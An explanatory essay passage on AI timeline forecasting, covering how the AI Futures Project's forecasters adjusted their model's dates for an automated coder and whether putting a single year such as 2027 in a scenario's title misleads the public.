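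A model's output and its author's belief are separate forecasts. Brendan Halstead, one of the group's forecasters, thought the model was too confident when it gave an automated coder a 70 percent chance of arriving by January 2030, so he lowered the figure to 60 percent. Lifland had earlier moved the date for a similar milestone from the model's December 2028 to 2030, to allow for unnoticed mistakes. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate, but three months later he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. Publishing both figures lets others check whether such adjustments improve the forecasts.

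### Does naming a year do harm?

Some critics object to giving a year at all. The Japanese technology editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, did not dispute that AGI might arrive, but the specific year made *AI 2027* seem to him closer to fortune-telling than to a technical forecast. In his view, people recognise real turning points only afterwards, so no simulation can predict the month. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, from MIRI, an institute that studies risks from AI, predicts a backlash if the named year passes uneventfully, even though nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95 percent sure that transformative AI would arrive even within twenty years.

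The confusion had already begun by January 2026, when news articles discussed the group's later dates. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to correct common misunderstandings. To reduce public confusion, they also changed whose parameters their website displays by default.

The usual reply is that people can correct an explicit model, unlike a vague warning. The AI Futures Project has made such corrections several times. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group had written down how much it assumed AI was speeding up research,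 so readers can compare that assumption with METR's November estimate. If the estimate was right, AI was already speeding up research much more than the December model had allowed, and the December correction went in the wrong direction.

This is a good defence of explicit models, but not of putting a single year in a title. Most of the harm comes from people who see the year without its range and plan for nothing else. Zvi advises them to reject any plan that assumes the crucial events cannot happen in 2027, or that fails if they happen later. A forecaster can help by giving the range as much prominence as the central date, and by leaving out the month when her models disagree by decades.
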